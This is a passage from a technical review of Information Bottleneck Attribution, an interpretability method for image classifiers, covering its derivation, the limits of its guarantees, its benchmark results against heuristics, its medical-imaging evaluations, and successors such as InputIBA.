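IBA works on a layer that still preserves positions in the image. Schulz and colleagues use layer conv3_4 of ResNet-50 and layer conv4_1 of VGG-16, two standard image classifiers. With the usual input of 224×224 pixels, each of these layers has 28×28 locations and 512 channels, or $k = 401{,}408$ activations. The method then takes six steps:

1. Run many images through the network and record the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each activation in the layer. The documentation of the IBA code library suggests about 10,000 images.
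2. Run the image of interest as far as the chosen layer, which gives its activations $R$.
3. Assign each activation a mask value $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and mix the activation with Gaussian noise:

$$Z = \lambda R + (1 - \lambda)\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2).$$

4. Pass $Z$ to the rest of the network and adjust the mask, leaving the network's weights alone, to minimise

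$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_I.$$

5. At each location, add up the information that passes through the 512 channels.
6. Stretch the 28×28 grid to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps with weighted averages of neighbouring values.

The cross-entropy $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the negative log of the probability that the network gives to the target class, so it is low when that probability stays high. $\mathcal{L}_I$ estimates how much information $Z$ retains about $R$. This broadly resembles earlier methods that look for a small mask that preserves the prediction, but IBA penalises the information that passes through rather than the size of the mask.

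Where $\lambda = 1$, the later layers receive the original activation, and where $\lambda = 0$, they receive only noise. IBA fades the signal as it adds noise because adding noise to the full signal would increase the variance and give the later layers values outside the range they learned to handle. The result still doesn't match the original distribution exactly. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 everywhere, signal and noise each contribute a quarter of the original variance, so $Z$ has half the variance of $R$. Schulz and colleagues point out that the mean can also shift, since the mask depends on the image and may therefore correlate with the activations.

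### Two ways to find the mask

The Per-Sample Bottleneck fits a new mask to each image. It sets $\lambda = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\alpha)$, which keeps $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for any real $\alpha$. It starts from $\alpha = 5$, where $\lambda \approx 0.993$ and almost everything passes. The Adam optimiser then takes 10 steps, each using 10 copies of the image with different noise, so one heatmap requires 100 runs of the model.

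Fitted this way, the mask tends to develop a grid pattern. Some pooling and convolution layers skip parts of their input, and the mask can shut off the skipped positions at no cost to the prediction. Schulz and colleagues prevent this by blurring the mask with a Gaussian kernel of width $\sigma_s$ during the fit:

$$\lambda = \mathrm{blur}\big(\sigma_s,\ \mathrm{sigmoid}(\alpha)\big).$$

Blurring during the fit has a different effect from blurring the finished heatmap, because it also averages the gradients of neighbouring positions, which changes the mask that the optimiser finds. The blur is a practical fix that doesn't follow from the information bottleneck, and its width was chosen by trial from 0.5, 1 and 2.

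The Readout Bottleneck trains a second network to predict the mask. The classifier first processes the image without noise. The second network takes feature maps from several depths, resizes them to a common grid, and converts them into mask values with three 1×1 convolutions. The classifier then processes the image again with noise added. The second network is trained on the whole ImageNet training set with the same objective, and can then produce new heatmaps without further optimisation. Schulz and colleagues nevertheless recommend the Per-Sample version, which performed better in their tests and requires only the mean and variance of the layer. The rest of this section refers to the Per-Sample version unless stated otherwise.

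### Deriving the upper bound

The information that $Z$ retains about $R$ is the mutual information

$$I(R;Z) = \mathbb{E}_R\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P(Z \mid R)\,\|\,P(Z))\big].$$

$P(Z \mid R)$ is easy to write down because only Gaussian noise remains once the activations are fixed. Computing $P(Z)$, the distribution of $Z$ over all images, would require integrating over every feature map the network could produce. Schulz and colleagues therefore replace it with $Q(Z) = \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2)$, which treats the activations as Gaussian and independent.

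To see what this substitution does, split the logarithm inside the KL divergence:

$$\ln\frac{p(z \mid r)}{p(z)} = \ln\frac{p(z \mid r)}{q(z)} - \ln\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}.$$

Averaged over images and noise, the left-hand side is $I(R;Z)$ and the first term on the right is the information loss $\mathcal{L}_I = \mathbb{E}_R[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P(Z \mid R)\,\|\,Q(Z))]$. The last term averages to another KL divergence, which can't be negative. Hence

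$$I(R;Z) = \mathcal{L}_I - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P(Z)\,\|\,Q(Z)) \le \mathcal{L}_I.$$

A poor choice of $Q$ therefore makes the estimate too high on average, never too low.

The cross-entropy also stands in for a quantity that nobody can compute, the information $I(Y;Z)$ about the label. No predictor can achieve an average cross-entropy below the remaining uncertainty $H(Y \mid Z)$, so $I(Y;Z) \ge H(Y) - \mathcal{L}_{CE}$, and since the mask doesn't affect $H(Y)$, lowering the cross-entropy raises a lower bound on the information about the label. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, use this argument to justify the objective. Putting the two bounds together gives

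$$I(Y;Z) - \beta\,I(R;Z) \;\ge\; H(Y) - \mathcal{L}_{CE} - \beta\,\mathcal{L}_I,$$

so minimising IBA's loss raises a lower bound on the bottleneck objective, with the layer's activations $R$ in place of the input $X$.

### One activation worked through

Let $r = (R - \mu)/\sigma$ be an activation's standardised value, the number of standard deviations by which it differs from its mean. In these units $Q$ is the standard normal distribution, and $Z$ has mean $\lambda r$ and standard deviation $1 - \lambda$. The formula for the KL divergence between two Gaussians then gives

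$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = -\ln(1 - \lambda) + \frac{(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2 r^2}{2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

in nats. For $\lambda = 0.5$ and $r = 2$ this is $0.693 + 0.625 - 0.5 = 0.818$ nats, or about 1.18 bits. The table converts the result to bits for other mask values.

| $\lambda$ | Bits for an average activation ($r = 0$) | Bits for an unusual activation ($r = 2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
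| 0.5 | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| 0.9 | 2.61 | 4.94 |
| 0.993 | 6.50 | 9.35 |

An activation at its mean still gets a positive score, because learning that a value is ordinary rules out extreme ones. The unusual activation scores higher at every mask value above zero. Sarpong and Commey describe the noise scale at each location as the attribution, but the scores of two activations with identical noise can differ by a factor of more than two, as the row for $\lambda = 0.5$ shows. The scores have no upper limit, since a real number that passes without noise carries unlimited information.

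The bound can be loose. Suppose that the activation's values across images exactly follow a standard normal distribution, and fix $\lambda$ at 0.5. Signal and noise then have equal strength, and the exact mutual information is $\tfrac12\log_2(1 + 1) = 0.5$ bits. Averaging the same formula over $r$ gives $\mathcal{L}_I = 0.64$ bits. If a second channel carries an identical activation with independent noise, $\mathcal{L}_I$ doubles to 1.28 bits, but the exact value rises only to $\tfrac12\log_2 3 = 0.79$ bits, because the second channel mostly repeats the first. Convolutional channels and neighbouring locations are often correlated, so real layers will contain many such repetitions. *Why did my Neural Network do that?*, Elflein's review of the IBA paper, raises this objection and concludes that high scores should be treated with care but zeros are still reliable.

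The upper bound also applies only to an average over images, whereas a heatmap shows the KL divergence for one image. Individual scores can therefore be too low as well as too high, although Schulz and colleagues say that IBA returns an upper bound on the information each region provides. In the single-channel example, the exact $P(Z)$ is a normal distribution with variance ½. Measured against this distribution, the activation with $r = 2$ contributes 1.58 bits, more than its score of 1.18, and the activation with $r = 0$ contributes 0.14 bits, less than its score of 0.46.

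### What zero bits guarantees

The KL divergence for an activation is zero only if $\lambda = 0$, so a location with zero bits passes only noise. If the network still predicts the target class, the original activations there weren't necessary for that prediction. This holds however badly $Q$ approximates $P(Z)$, and it doesn't really depend on information theory, because replacing the activations with noise and running the network would show the same thing.

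IBA's guarantee is more useful than a zero from occlusion, which tests one patch at a time and so can miss both the bird's head and its tail. IBA replaces all of its zero-scored locations at once, and the prediction still holds. The remaining locations are therefore together sufficient for the prediction, at the noise levels the mask sets.

One has to check whether the prediction survived the noise. Schulz and colleagues found that for $\beta \ge 1000/k$ the mask discards everything, and the probability of the correct class falls to 0. Every region then has zero bits, even though the network needed some of them. The check is easy with the IBA library, whose `restrict_flow()` function makes a prediction with the noise in place.

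A score close to zero guarantees less than a score of exactly zero. In Schulz and colleagues' VGG-16 example, monkeys' faces score up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree scores close to zero, so they conclude that the tree is guaranteed to be unnecessary. Their derivation supports this only for exact zeros, which a sigmoid can approach but never reach. Suppose that all 512 channels at a location have $\lambda = 0.1$ and that $r^2$ averages 1. Each channel scores 0.022 bits, and the location scores about 11 bits. Divided among the 64 pixels that the location covers, this is less than 0.2 bits per pixel, which would look like zero on a scale that runs to 3. Yet 10 bits are enough to identify one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The estimate probably overstates how much information gets through, but confirming that a faint region is unnecessary would require setting its mask to exactly zero and running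 the network again.

Even an exact zero applies only to the network with noise added. Schulz and colleagues concede that the network might still use information from the region when there is no noise. Redundant evidence makes this likely, as in the OR model, where either input is enough. For example, a photograph might show two birds, each covering a tenth of the layer's locations at an average of 0.5 nats per activation. With $\beta = 10/k$, the penalty is 10 times the average information per activation, so each bird adds $10 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. If erasing one bird lowers the probability of "bird" from 0.99 to 0.98, the cross-entropy rises by about 0.01. Erasing that bird therefore lowers the objective, even if the original network used both birds equally.

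IBA won't always erase one of the two birds. For small $\lambda$, the number of bits grows roughly with the square of $\lambda$, so when a network adds up evidence from both birds, keeping a faint copy of each can take fewer bits than keeping a clear copy of one. If two runs each erase a different bird, each map correctly shows that the erased bird was unnecessary, but it doesn't follow that the network needs neither. The maps also don't show that the network ignored either bird. Someone auditing a medical classifier for reliance on a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray could get zero bits for the label just because the lungs were also sufficient.

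The guarantee also depends on what replaces the activations. Independent Gaussian noise lacks the correlations of real activations, so the later layers still receive an out-of-distribution input, though a milder one than a blanked patch would produce. A region that is unnecessary when replaced with noise might be necessary under another baseline value. One solution is to train the network with the bottlenecks in place, so that it makes its predictions with the noise present. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) does this for vision transformers by restricting what their attention layers can pass on. This doesn't help with an already trained classifier, which is the case IBA addresses.

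### From the layer back to the pixels

IBA measures information in an intermediate layer, while its heatmap covers the input pixels. Each location in VGG-16's conv4_1 lies above an 8×8 block of pixels but responds to a 60×60 patch, because every convolution and pooling layer below it draws on a wider area. A single pixel therefore influences around 50 locations. If the location directly above a pixel has zero bits but its neighbours don't, the pixel can still affect the prediction through them. The mask completely blocks a pixel's influence only if the zero-bit area extends about 30 pixels from it in every direction.

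High scores are just as imprecise, since they show only that some information from a 60-pixel patch passed through the bottleneck. Interpolation smooths the map further, and at deeper layers, where the grids are coarser, the map becomes a blur. Summing over channels also hides how the information is distributed among them, so a location where one channel passes a great deal can get the same score as one where hundreds of channels each pass a little.

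The correspondence can fail altogether outside convolutional networks. Zhang and colleagues applied IBA to a hidden layer of a recurrent network that classified film reviews, and in their example it gave high scores to every word. A recurrent network reads a text in order, so its state at one word also reflects earlier words. Zhang and colleagues' method avoids this problem by moving the bottleneck to the input.

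Moving IBA itself to an earlier layer would sharpen its maps, but the approximation $Q$ is worse there. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a photograph of a broom, moving the bottleneck in steps from conv4_1 towards the first layer of VGG-16. The broom gradually disappeared from the map, and the scores spread evenly over the image. They attribute this to the overestimate of $I(R;Z)$, which makes the objective penalise every feature too heavily and remove more of them. They also assume that the network relied on the broom, which is a judgement of plausibility, but a map with nearly equal scores everywhere is uninformative whatever the network used.

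### What the number of bits depends on

In Schulz and colleagues' results for ResNet-50, the amount of information depends heavily on $\beta$, although they argue that bits provide an absolute frame of reference for comparing scores between models, inputs and regions. The following table gives the average information loss per activation, $\mathcal{L}_I / k$, and the share of images for which the network's first choice was the correct label. That share is 0.760 for the original network without a bottleneck.

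| $\beta$ | Information loss per activation, Per-Sample | Top-1 accuracy, Per-Sample | Top-1 accuracy, Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01/k$ | 3.174 | 1.000 | 0.761 |
| $0.1/k$ | 0.525 | 0.963 | 0.756 |
| $1/k$ | 0.248 | 1.000 | 0.735 |
| $10/k$ | 0.098 | 0.984 | 0.660 |
| $100/k$ | 0.019 | 0.427 | 0.302 |

The information in the Per-Sample maps falls by a factor of about 28 as $\beta$ increases from $0.1/k$ to $100/k$. Information theory doesn't determine which value of $\beta$ is right for an explanation. Schulz and colleagues chose $10/k$, the layer, and the width of the blur by searching for the best degradation score, one of the benchmarks they then used to compare IBA with other methods.

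Changing $\beta$ may affect the ranking of regions less than the number of bits. Schulz and colleagues found similar heatmaps at $\beta = 0.1/k$ and $\beta = 1/k$, though more information passed at the lower value. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023), which adapts IBA to models that match images with captions, reports that even values of $\beta$ that are too large or too small produce maps with similar relative importance. In *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn that a different $\beta$ can produce an entirely different explanation. They were promoting a rival method that doesn't use $\beta$, but their warning must be right at the extremes, because a mask that discards all information can't rank regions.

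The score also depends on the noise. Zhu and colleagues observe that the theory allows any mean and variance, provided that the noise is independent of the activations. Halving the noise's standard deviation and adjusting $Q$ to match puts an activation with $r = 2$ at 4 standard deviations from the mean and raises its score at $\lambda = 0.5$ from 1.18 to 3.34 bits. The optimiser would probably respond by lowering $\lambda$, so the final score might change less. Schulz and colleagues sensibly use the layer's own mean and variance, but these depend on the images used to estimate them. The IBA library also sets a minimum standard deviation of 0.01, because activations that hardly vary could otherwise have very large standardised values.

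The noise also makes the fit random. Schulz and colleagues say that heatmaps of the same image may vary slightly between runs. Zhu and colleagues consider this variation a more serious defect, because the optimisation has many local optima and different noise samples can lead to different ones. Repeating the fit several times would show how much a particular heatmap varies.

The size of the totals is another reason for caution. At $\beta = 10/k$, the average loss of 0.098 nats per activation adds up to about 57,000 bits for the whole layer. This total could be off by a factor of two, because Schulz and colleagues report a loss of 2.5 at the starting point, where $\lambda \approx 0.993$, while the formula above gives 5.0 nats. Either way, it is thousands of times more than the 10 bits that a label with 1,000 possible values can contain. Part of the excess comes from counting correlated activations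 separately, and the rest arises because the mask can only fade activations in place, whereas the ideal bottleneck of Tishby and colleagues could recode the whole image as a short message about its class.

A score of 3 bits per pixel therefore estimates how much detail about the layer's activations IBA let through while preserving the answer, not how much information the pixel supplies about the answer. Zhu and colleagues similarly object that the scores don't directly reflect the connection between a feature and $I(Y;Z)$. Comparisons in bits are reasonable between regions of one map, and perhaps between images with the same network and settings. Comparing two networks is much harder to justify, because their layers may differ in how redundant their channels are.

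### Does the map explain the original prediction?

With Per-Sample masks at $\beta = 10/k$, ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy rose from 0.760 to 0.984, although the noise had removed most of the information in the layer. Accuracy rose because Schulz and colleagues had fitted each mask using the image's correct label, not because the network had become better at recognising images. With masks from the Readout network, which predicts them without seeing the label, accuracy at the same $\beta$ fell to 0.660.

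Schulz and colleagues explain the increase as the removal of negative evidence, meaning features that favoured other classes. This is plausible, because if a photograph contains a dog and a cat and the network classifies it as "cat", a mask fitted to "dog" can cover the cat, and the network will then predict "dog". For the Per-Sample version, they also infer from the high final probabilities that the mask removed only negative evidence. That doesn't follow, since erasing one of two birds also leaves the probability of "bird" high.

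The mask might also have produced some of the correct answers without good evidence for them. A mask fitted to the label can reveal the label through its own shape, and this one has 401,408 adjustable values, although the blur and the noise limit how precisely the optimiser can exploit them. Fitting masks to wrong labels would help measure this effect. If a mask could make the network answer "zebra" on photographs without a zebra or anything like one, the negative-evidence explanation would be incomplete.

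Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, describe a related failure in models that match images with text. The bottleneck objective rewards any dependence between the image and the caption, even if the caption describes something else. This produces what they call a forced explanation, a heatmap that highlights parts of the image for a caption that doesn't fit it. They study mismatched pairs in a dataset rather than classifier labels, and they propose their own method as the remedy. But IBA's objective has the same property, because it lowers the cross-entropy for whatever target the user specifies and cannot indicate that the image contains no evidence for that target.

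How well the map explains the original prediction therefore depends on what the network predicted. At $\beta = 10/k$, the network's prediction changed from wrong to correct for at least 22% of the images. For these images, the map can't explain the original prediction, because it shows which features would support a different one. Someone investigating an error should fit the mask to the class the network chose. The IBA code allows this because the user supplies the target.

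For the other images, and for any mask fitted to the network's own choice, the map identifies features that are enough for the prediction once IBA has suppressed the competing evidence, but it leaves out part of the explanation. If the network originally gave "cat" a probability of 0.6 because the dog lowered it, the mask can raise this to nearly 1 by removing the dog. The dog then gets a score near zero even though it changed the output considerably. Zhu and colleagues note that the KL divergence can't be negative, so IBA can't mark a feature as evidence against a class. An objective that penalised any change to the network's original probabilities, up or down, would come closer to explaining the network's original prediction.

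## Did the first bottleneck method outperform the heuristics?

In its original tests, IBA beat every competing method in five of six settings, but it won by a large margin only at locating objects. In the test that removes parts of the image, IBA scored almost the same as Guided Grad-CAM, a heuristic method. Medical researchers who later used IBA on their own images got mixed results.

### The 2020 comparison

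Schulz and colleagues compared both versions of IBA with ten baselines on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both pretrained on ImageNet. They ran the degradation test with two tile sizes on each network and the bounding-box test once on each, for six settings in total. The table shows IBA's scores and the best baseline score. For the Per-Sample version, it shows the best score from three values of $\beta$.

| Setting | IBA, Per-Sample | IBA, Readout | Best baseline | Per-Sample margin |
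|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degradation, ResNet-50, 8×8 tiles | 0.573 | 0.536 | 0.565 (Guided Grad-CAM) | +0.008 |
| Degradation, ResNet-50, 14×14 tiles | 0.573 | 0.536 | 0.577 (Guided Grad-CAM) | −0.004 |
| Degradation, VGG-16, 8×8 tiles | 0.582 | 0.490 | 0.555 (Guided Grad-CAM) | +0.027 |
| Degradation, VGG-16, 14×14 tiles | 0.585 | 0.536 | 0.576 (Guided Grad-CAM) | +0.009 |
| Bounding boxes, ResNet-50 | 0.620 | 0.484 | 0.468 (Guided Grad-CAM) | +0.152 |
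| Bounding boxes, VGG-16 | 0.593 | 0.437 | 0.441 (LRP) | +0.152 |

The degradation scores come from the whole ImageNet validation set, so chance probably explains little of the difference between methods. Tile size matters more, since it determines which method wins on ResNet-50. Schulz and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable where IBA lost by 0.004, but that description would also fit the setting where IBA won by 0.008.

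The result also depends on $\beta$. At the recommended value, $\beta = 10/k$, IBA performs best in the same five settings. At $\beta = 100/k$, it performs worse than Guided Grad-CAM in all four degradation settings.

IBA also did well in Sensitivity-n, where the Per-Sample version with $\beta = 10/k$ had the highest correlations on both networks once the test removed more than about 2,000 pixels. It passed the parameter-randomisation check as well. Randomising only the last layer lowered the average structural similarity to the original maps by around 0.4. The maps of SmoothGrad and integrated gradients changed more, so IBA has no advantage over them on this check.

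These scores are weak evidence that a theoretical derivation alone produces better attributions. The Readout version has the same information-theoretic objective as the Per-Sample version, but it beat every baseline in only one setting, bounding boxes on ResNet-50. Integrated gradients, a method derived from axioms, scored below both SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM in all six settings. Much of the Per-Sample version's lead over the Readout version probably comes from fitting a separate mask for each image and target class.

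### Tuning and other advantages

Schulz and colleagues tuned IBA by grid search on the degradation score itself. Trying every combination of the values they list for the learning rate, $\beta$, the number of steps, the batch size and the blur would take 3,024 runs. The baselines kept the settings their authors had suggested.

The one exception was LRP, for which they added a second variant because it did better on bounding boxes. The second variant scored 0.441 on VGG-16, against 0.397 for the more common one, and became the best baseline in that setting. Occlusion gained even more from using 14×14 patches instead of 8×8, which raised its degradation score by 0.066 to 0.146, depending on the network and tile size. Guided Grad-CAM has fewer settings to adjust and might not improve as much, but a gain of 0.03 would have put it ahead of IBA in every degradation setting.

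IBA's objective also resembles the test, since both favour a small set of features that is enough for the prediction. This makes a good score from IBA less impressive, though the comparison isn't circular, because IBA adds noise inside the network while the test replaces pixels with a constant.

*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) names two other common confounders, the post-processing of the attributions and the choice of model output to explain. Post-processing had a large effect in the 2020 results. On ResNet-50 with 8×8 tiles, the plain gradient scored 0.002, while the saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues, which take the absolute value of the same derivatives, scored 0.287. That difference is about ten times IBA's largest margin in the degradation test.

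### A high score despite failing the randomisation check

Guided backpropagation scored 0.491 on ResNet-50 with 8×8 tiles, ahead of SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, even though its maps barely depend on the network's weights. Guided Grad-CAM, IBA's closest rival, also fails the check for dependence on the weights. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021), a review, lists both methods as also failing the check with shuffled labels.

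Guided Grad-CAM multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation, which behaves much like an edge detector. This raised the degradation score by 0.029 to 0.059 over Grad-CAM alone. In every setting, the gain was larger than IBA's margin over Guided Grad-CAM.

One possible explanation is that objects have more edges than backgrounds. Grad-CAM would then select the rough region, and the edges would show which tiles in that region contain the object. The combined map would rank the tiles better even if guided backpropagation revealed nothing about the network. Multiplying Grad-CAM by the output of an ordinary edge detector would test this.

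The plain gradient shows the opposite pattern. It passes the randomisation check but scores about the same as random attributions in the degradation test. A margin of 0.01 or 0.02 in that test is therefore weak evidence that IBA is more faithful than the other methods.

### Why IBA locates objects so well

The bounding-box result is much clearer. On ResNet-50, 62% of IBA's highest-scored pixels fell inside the box, compared with 47% for the best baseline. The grid search did not use the boxes, and IBA beat every baseline at all three values of $\beta$.

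However, the result at $\beta = 100/k$ is hard to interpret as evidence of faithfulness. With that much noise, ResNet-50 misclassified most images, yet IBA still scored 0.574 on the boxes, well above any baseline. A mask evidently doesn't have to preserve the prediction to locate the object, which suggests that IBA's success on this test depends little on its guarantee about zero bits.

Part of IBA's lead may come from the layer each method uses. IBA uses a middle layer, Grad-CAM usually uses the last convolutional layer, and most gradient methods go back to the pixels. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, point out that a method applied at a late layer has an easier task because it explains only the rest of the network. They evaluated methods at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer of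 VGG19 and ResNet152. When they compared methods at the same layer, the differences between some of them essentially disappeared.

Rao and colleagues also found that smoothing the finished maps significantly improved localisation for some methods, and that integrated gradients performed well after smoothing. IBA's maps are already smooth because of its blur and interpolation. The bounding-box score penalises scattered pixels, so smoothness could explain some of IBA's lead over pixel-level methods. It can't easily explain the lead over Grad-CAM, which also interpolates its maps from a coarse grid. IBA's finer grid is a more likely explanation for that lead.

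LRP might also have done better with more careful tuning. Rao and colleagues found that it could outperform all the other methods they tested, but only with well-chosen rules and parameters, which depended on the architecture. Their localisation test used grids of four images rather than bounding boxes, so the results may not transfer exactly. A fairer comparison would run Grad-CAM at IBA's layer, smooth the pixel-level maps, and tune every method on images not used in the test.

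### Chest X-rays

Khakzar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested IBA on chest X-rays in *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features*. They trained a DenseNet-121 to recognise eight conditions in the NIH ChestX-ray8 dataset, thresholded the attribution maps, and compared them with boxes drawn by experts. They measured the overlap by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the map and the box share divided by the total area they cover together.

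They repeated the test on BrixIA, a dataset of COVID-19 X-rays with a severity score for each of six lung regions. Here the network had one output for mild or no disease (scores of 0 or 1), one for a score of 2 and one for a score of 3.

| Method | NIH, mean IoU | BrixIA, score 0/1 | BrixIA, score 2 | BrixIA, score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.114 | 0.040 | 0.019 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.076 | 0.176 | 0.130 | 0.140 |
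| LRP | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.077 | 0.110 | 0.000 | 0.011 |
| IBA | 0.114 | 0.145 | 0.130 | 0.222 |

IBA beat Grad-CAM in all four columns, but on the NIH images it only tied with the plain gradient, the oldest and simplest method in the comparison. On BrixIA it lost to integrated gradients for the mildest cases, tied with it for the middle group, and won for the most severe. LRP's three zeros look more like a problem with the implementation or the threshold than a fair measure of the method.

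All of these overlaps are low, perhaps partly because the network didn't use the same regions as the experts. Khakzar and colleagues trained one network with an ordinary loss and another with a loss that corrected for the imbalance in the data. The two classified almost equally well, with areas under the ROC curve (a standard measure of accuracy) of 0.790 and 0.788, but their mean overlaps, measured with a variant of IBA, were 0.024 and 0.065. So the overlap depends on how a network was trained as well as on the attribution method.

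IBA looks for a sufficient set of features, which also limits its overlap. On one BrixIA image it highlighted two regions with a severity score of 3 and left out others with the same score, presumably because two were enough for the prediction. A doctor who wants to see every affected region would find such a map misleading. In Khakzar and colleagues' deletion test, the network's output fell further when they removed regions chosen by a variant that looks for all the predictive features.

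### COVID-19 scans and blood cells

IBA's clearest medical success was on lung CT scans, though the evidence is weak. In *Information Bottleneck Attribution for Visual Explanations of Diagnosis and Prognosis*, Demir, Irmakci and colleagues (2021) asked four physicians to compare IBA's maps with Grad-CAM's on 30 scans of varying severity. The physicians preferred IBA in most cases and rated its localisation satisfactory in most of them. Demir and colleagues found that Grad-CAM tended to highlight too large an area, and conceded that IBA tended to highlight too small an area.

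The physicians judged whether the maps matched the lesions, which tests plausibility. It is uncertain whether the network used those lesions, because it wasn't a good classifier. Its accuracy was 73.87% on data in which about 77% of the cases were positive, so always answering "COVID-19" would have been right more often. Demir and colleagues also claim that IBA gives more stable estimates of severity, but they support this with example images rather than a measurement, and they compared IBA only with Grad-CAM.

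Sadafi, Adonkina and colleagues compared more methods in *Pixel-Level Explanation of Multiple Instance Learning Models in Biomedical Single Cell Images* (2023), and used tests that don't require human judgement. Their networks identified types of leukaemia from many images of a patient's blood cells. They tested Grad-CAM, LRP, IBA and InputIBA, in which Zhang and colleagues moved the bottleneck to the input. Besides insertion and deletion, they used Remove-and-Retrain (ROAR), which deletes the highest-scored pixels from the dataset, trains a new network on what remains, and measures how far accuracy falls.

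| Dataset | Best in ROAR | Best in insertion and deletion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepAPL, 106 patients | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| AML, 242 patients and donors | IBA and LRP | InputIBA and LRP |

IBA tied for first in only one of the four comparisons. That result is unclear, because Sadafi and colleagues rank LRP among the best in ROAR on the AML dataset but elsewhere describe its ROAR results as similar to random. They conclude that no method is best for every purpose. The networks were only moderately accurate, at 65% on DeepAPL and 68% on AML, which may have made the rankings less stable.

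IBA needed adjusting for this task too, so Sadafi and colleagues tried it at every convolutional layer of the network's ResNet backbone and chose the third, where it gave the best signal. They also tried several combinations of rules for LRP, which made the comparison between the two methods more even than in 2020.

### Who ran the comparisons

All of these groups had at least some interest in promoting a method. Schulz and colleagues invented IBA, Khakzar and colleagues were introducing improved versions of it, and Demir and colleagues presented IBA as their own proposal for medical imaging. Sadafi and colleagues come closest to neutral between IBA and the heuristics, because their software offers all four methods, but two of them, Khakzar and Navab, had helped develop InputIBA.

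The tie between IBA and the plain gradient on chest X-rays is more convincing because Khakzar and colleagues had little to gain from showing IBA level with a much older heuristic. They wanted their new versions to beat the original IBA, but they had also praised its theory and performance. IBA has since served mainly as a baseline for newer methods, whose developers have an incentive to show it performing worse. In *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck* (2025), for example, IBA had a combined score of 80.8 on a vision transformer, compared with 86.6 for a version of LRP adapted to transformers.

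## What did later bottleneck methods change, and how much information theory remains in them?

Each of IBA's successors fixes a particular fault, such as its coarse maps, its dependence on one layer, its need for a class label, or its noise. The fixes usually remove some of the information theory. CoIBA, a 2025 method for vision transformers, keeps most of it. The Narrowing Information Bottleneck, from the same year, computes no mutual information and is equivalent to integrated gradients on a hidden layer.

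### Moving the bottleneck to the pixels

IBA's maps are coarse because its Gaussian approximation gets worse at the earlier layers, where the grid is finer. Zhang and colleagues designed InputIBA (2021) to get around this. It finds the informative features at a deep layer and then works out which pixels produce them, in three stages:

1. Run ordinary IBA at a deep layer, such as conv4_1 of VGG-16. The result is a bottleneck $Z^*$ that retains the features the prediction needs.
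2. Search for a pixel mask $\lambda_G$, and noise to go with it, that have the same effect on the deep layer. The masked image passes through the first part of the network, while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the resulting activations from samples of $Z^*$. The search adjusts the mask and the noise until the two are hard to tell apart.
3. Solve the bottleneck problem again at the input, with a new pixel mask $\Lambda$ and the result of the second stage as prior knowledge about which pixels matter. The final mask $\Lambda^*$ is the attribution map.

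Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that others had masked pixels before, but they claim that using deep features to find the mask is new.

The prior changes what the information penalty measures. For a pixel whose value is $r$ standard deviations from its mean, the penalty in the third stage is

$$D = \ln\frac{1-\lambda_G\Lambda}{1-\Lambda} + \frac{(1-\Lambda)^2 + r^2\Lambda^2(1-\lambda_G)^2}{2(1-\lambda_G\Lambda)^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

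With $\lambda_G = 0$, this formula is the same as IBA's. With $\lambda_G = 1$, the penalty is zero for every $\Lambda$ below 1, so the third stage applies no penalty to a pixel that the second stage lets through completely. At $\Lambda = 0.9$ and $r = 2$, the penalty falls from 4.94 bits for $\lambda_G = 0$ to 1.05 bits for $\lambda_G = 0.9$. The final map therefore depends heavily on the second stage.

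InputIBA's penalty is also no longer an upper bound on the information that passes. IBA's penalty is a bound because it compares every image with the same distribution $Q$, whereas InputIBA's reference distribution depends on the pixel's own value. A penalty of zero can mean that the pixel already passes under the prior. Zhang and colleagues also concede that their formula treats pixels as independent, as IBA treats activations.

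The guarantee about zeros, however, becomes easier to interpret. The map shows mask values between 0 and 1 instead of bits. Where the mask is exactly zero, noise replaces the pixel itself, so unlike with IBA, information about that pixel can't reach the network through neighbouring locations in a hidden layer. The other conditions on IBA's guarantee still apply.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well the maps locate objects on 1,000 ImageNet images whose bounding boxes cover less than a third of the picture. Their measure, the effective heat ratio, divides the attribution inside the box by the number of pixels above a threshold, then takes the area under the curve as the threshold varies. InputIBA scored 0.476, compared with 0.356 for IBA, 0.283 for Grad-CAM and 0.155 for integrated gradients. Extremal perturbation, which searches directly for a smooth pixel mask that preserves the prediction,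 tied for second with guided backpropagation at 0.421. Guided backpropagation's maps barely depend on the network's weights, so a high score here is poor evidence of faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues present the measure as one of visual interpretability and fine detail.

InputIBA also had the best insertion and deletion scores on ImageNet, and the highest Sensitivity-n correlations when the test removed more than about 100 pixels. On film reviews, where IBA had failed by highlighting every word, InputIBA had the highest correlations when the test removed fewer than half the words. This supports the claim that the method doesn't need a convolutional network.

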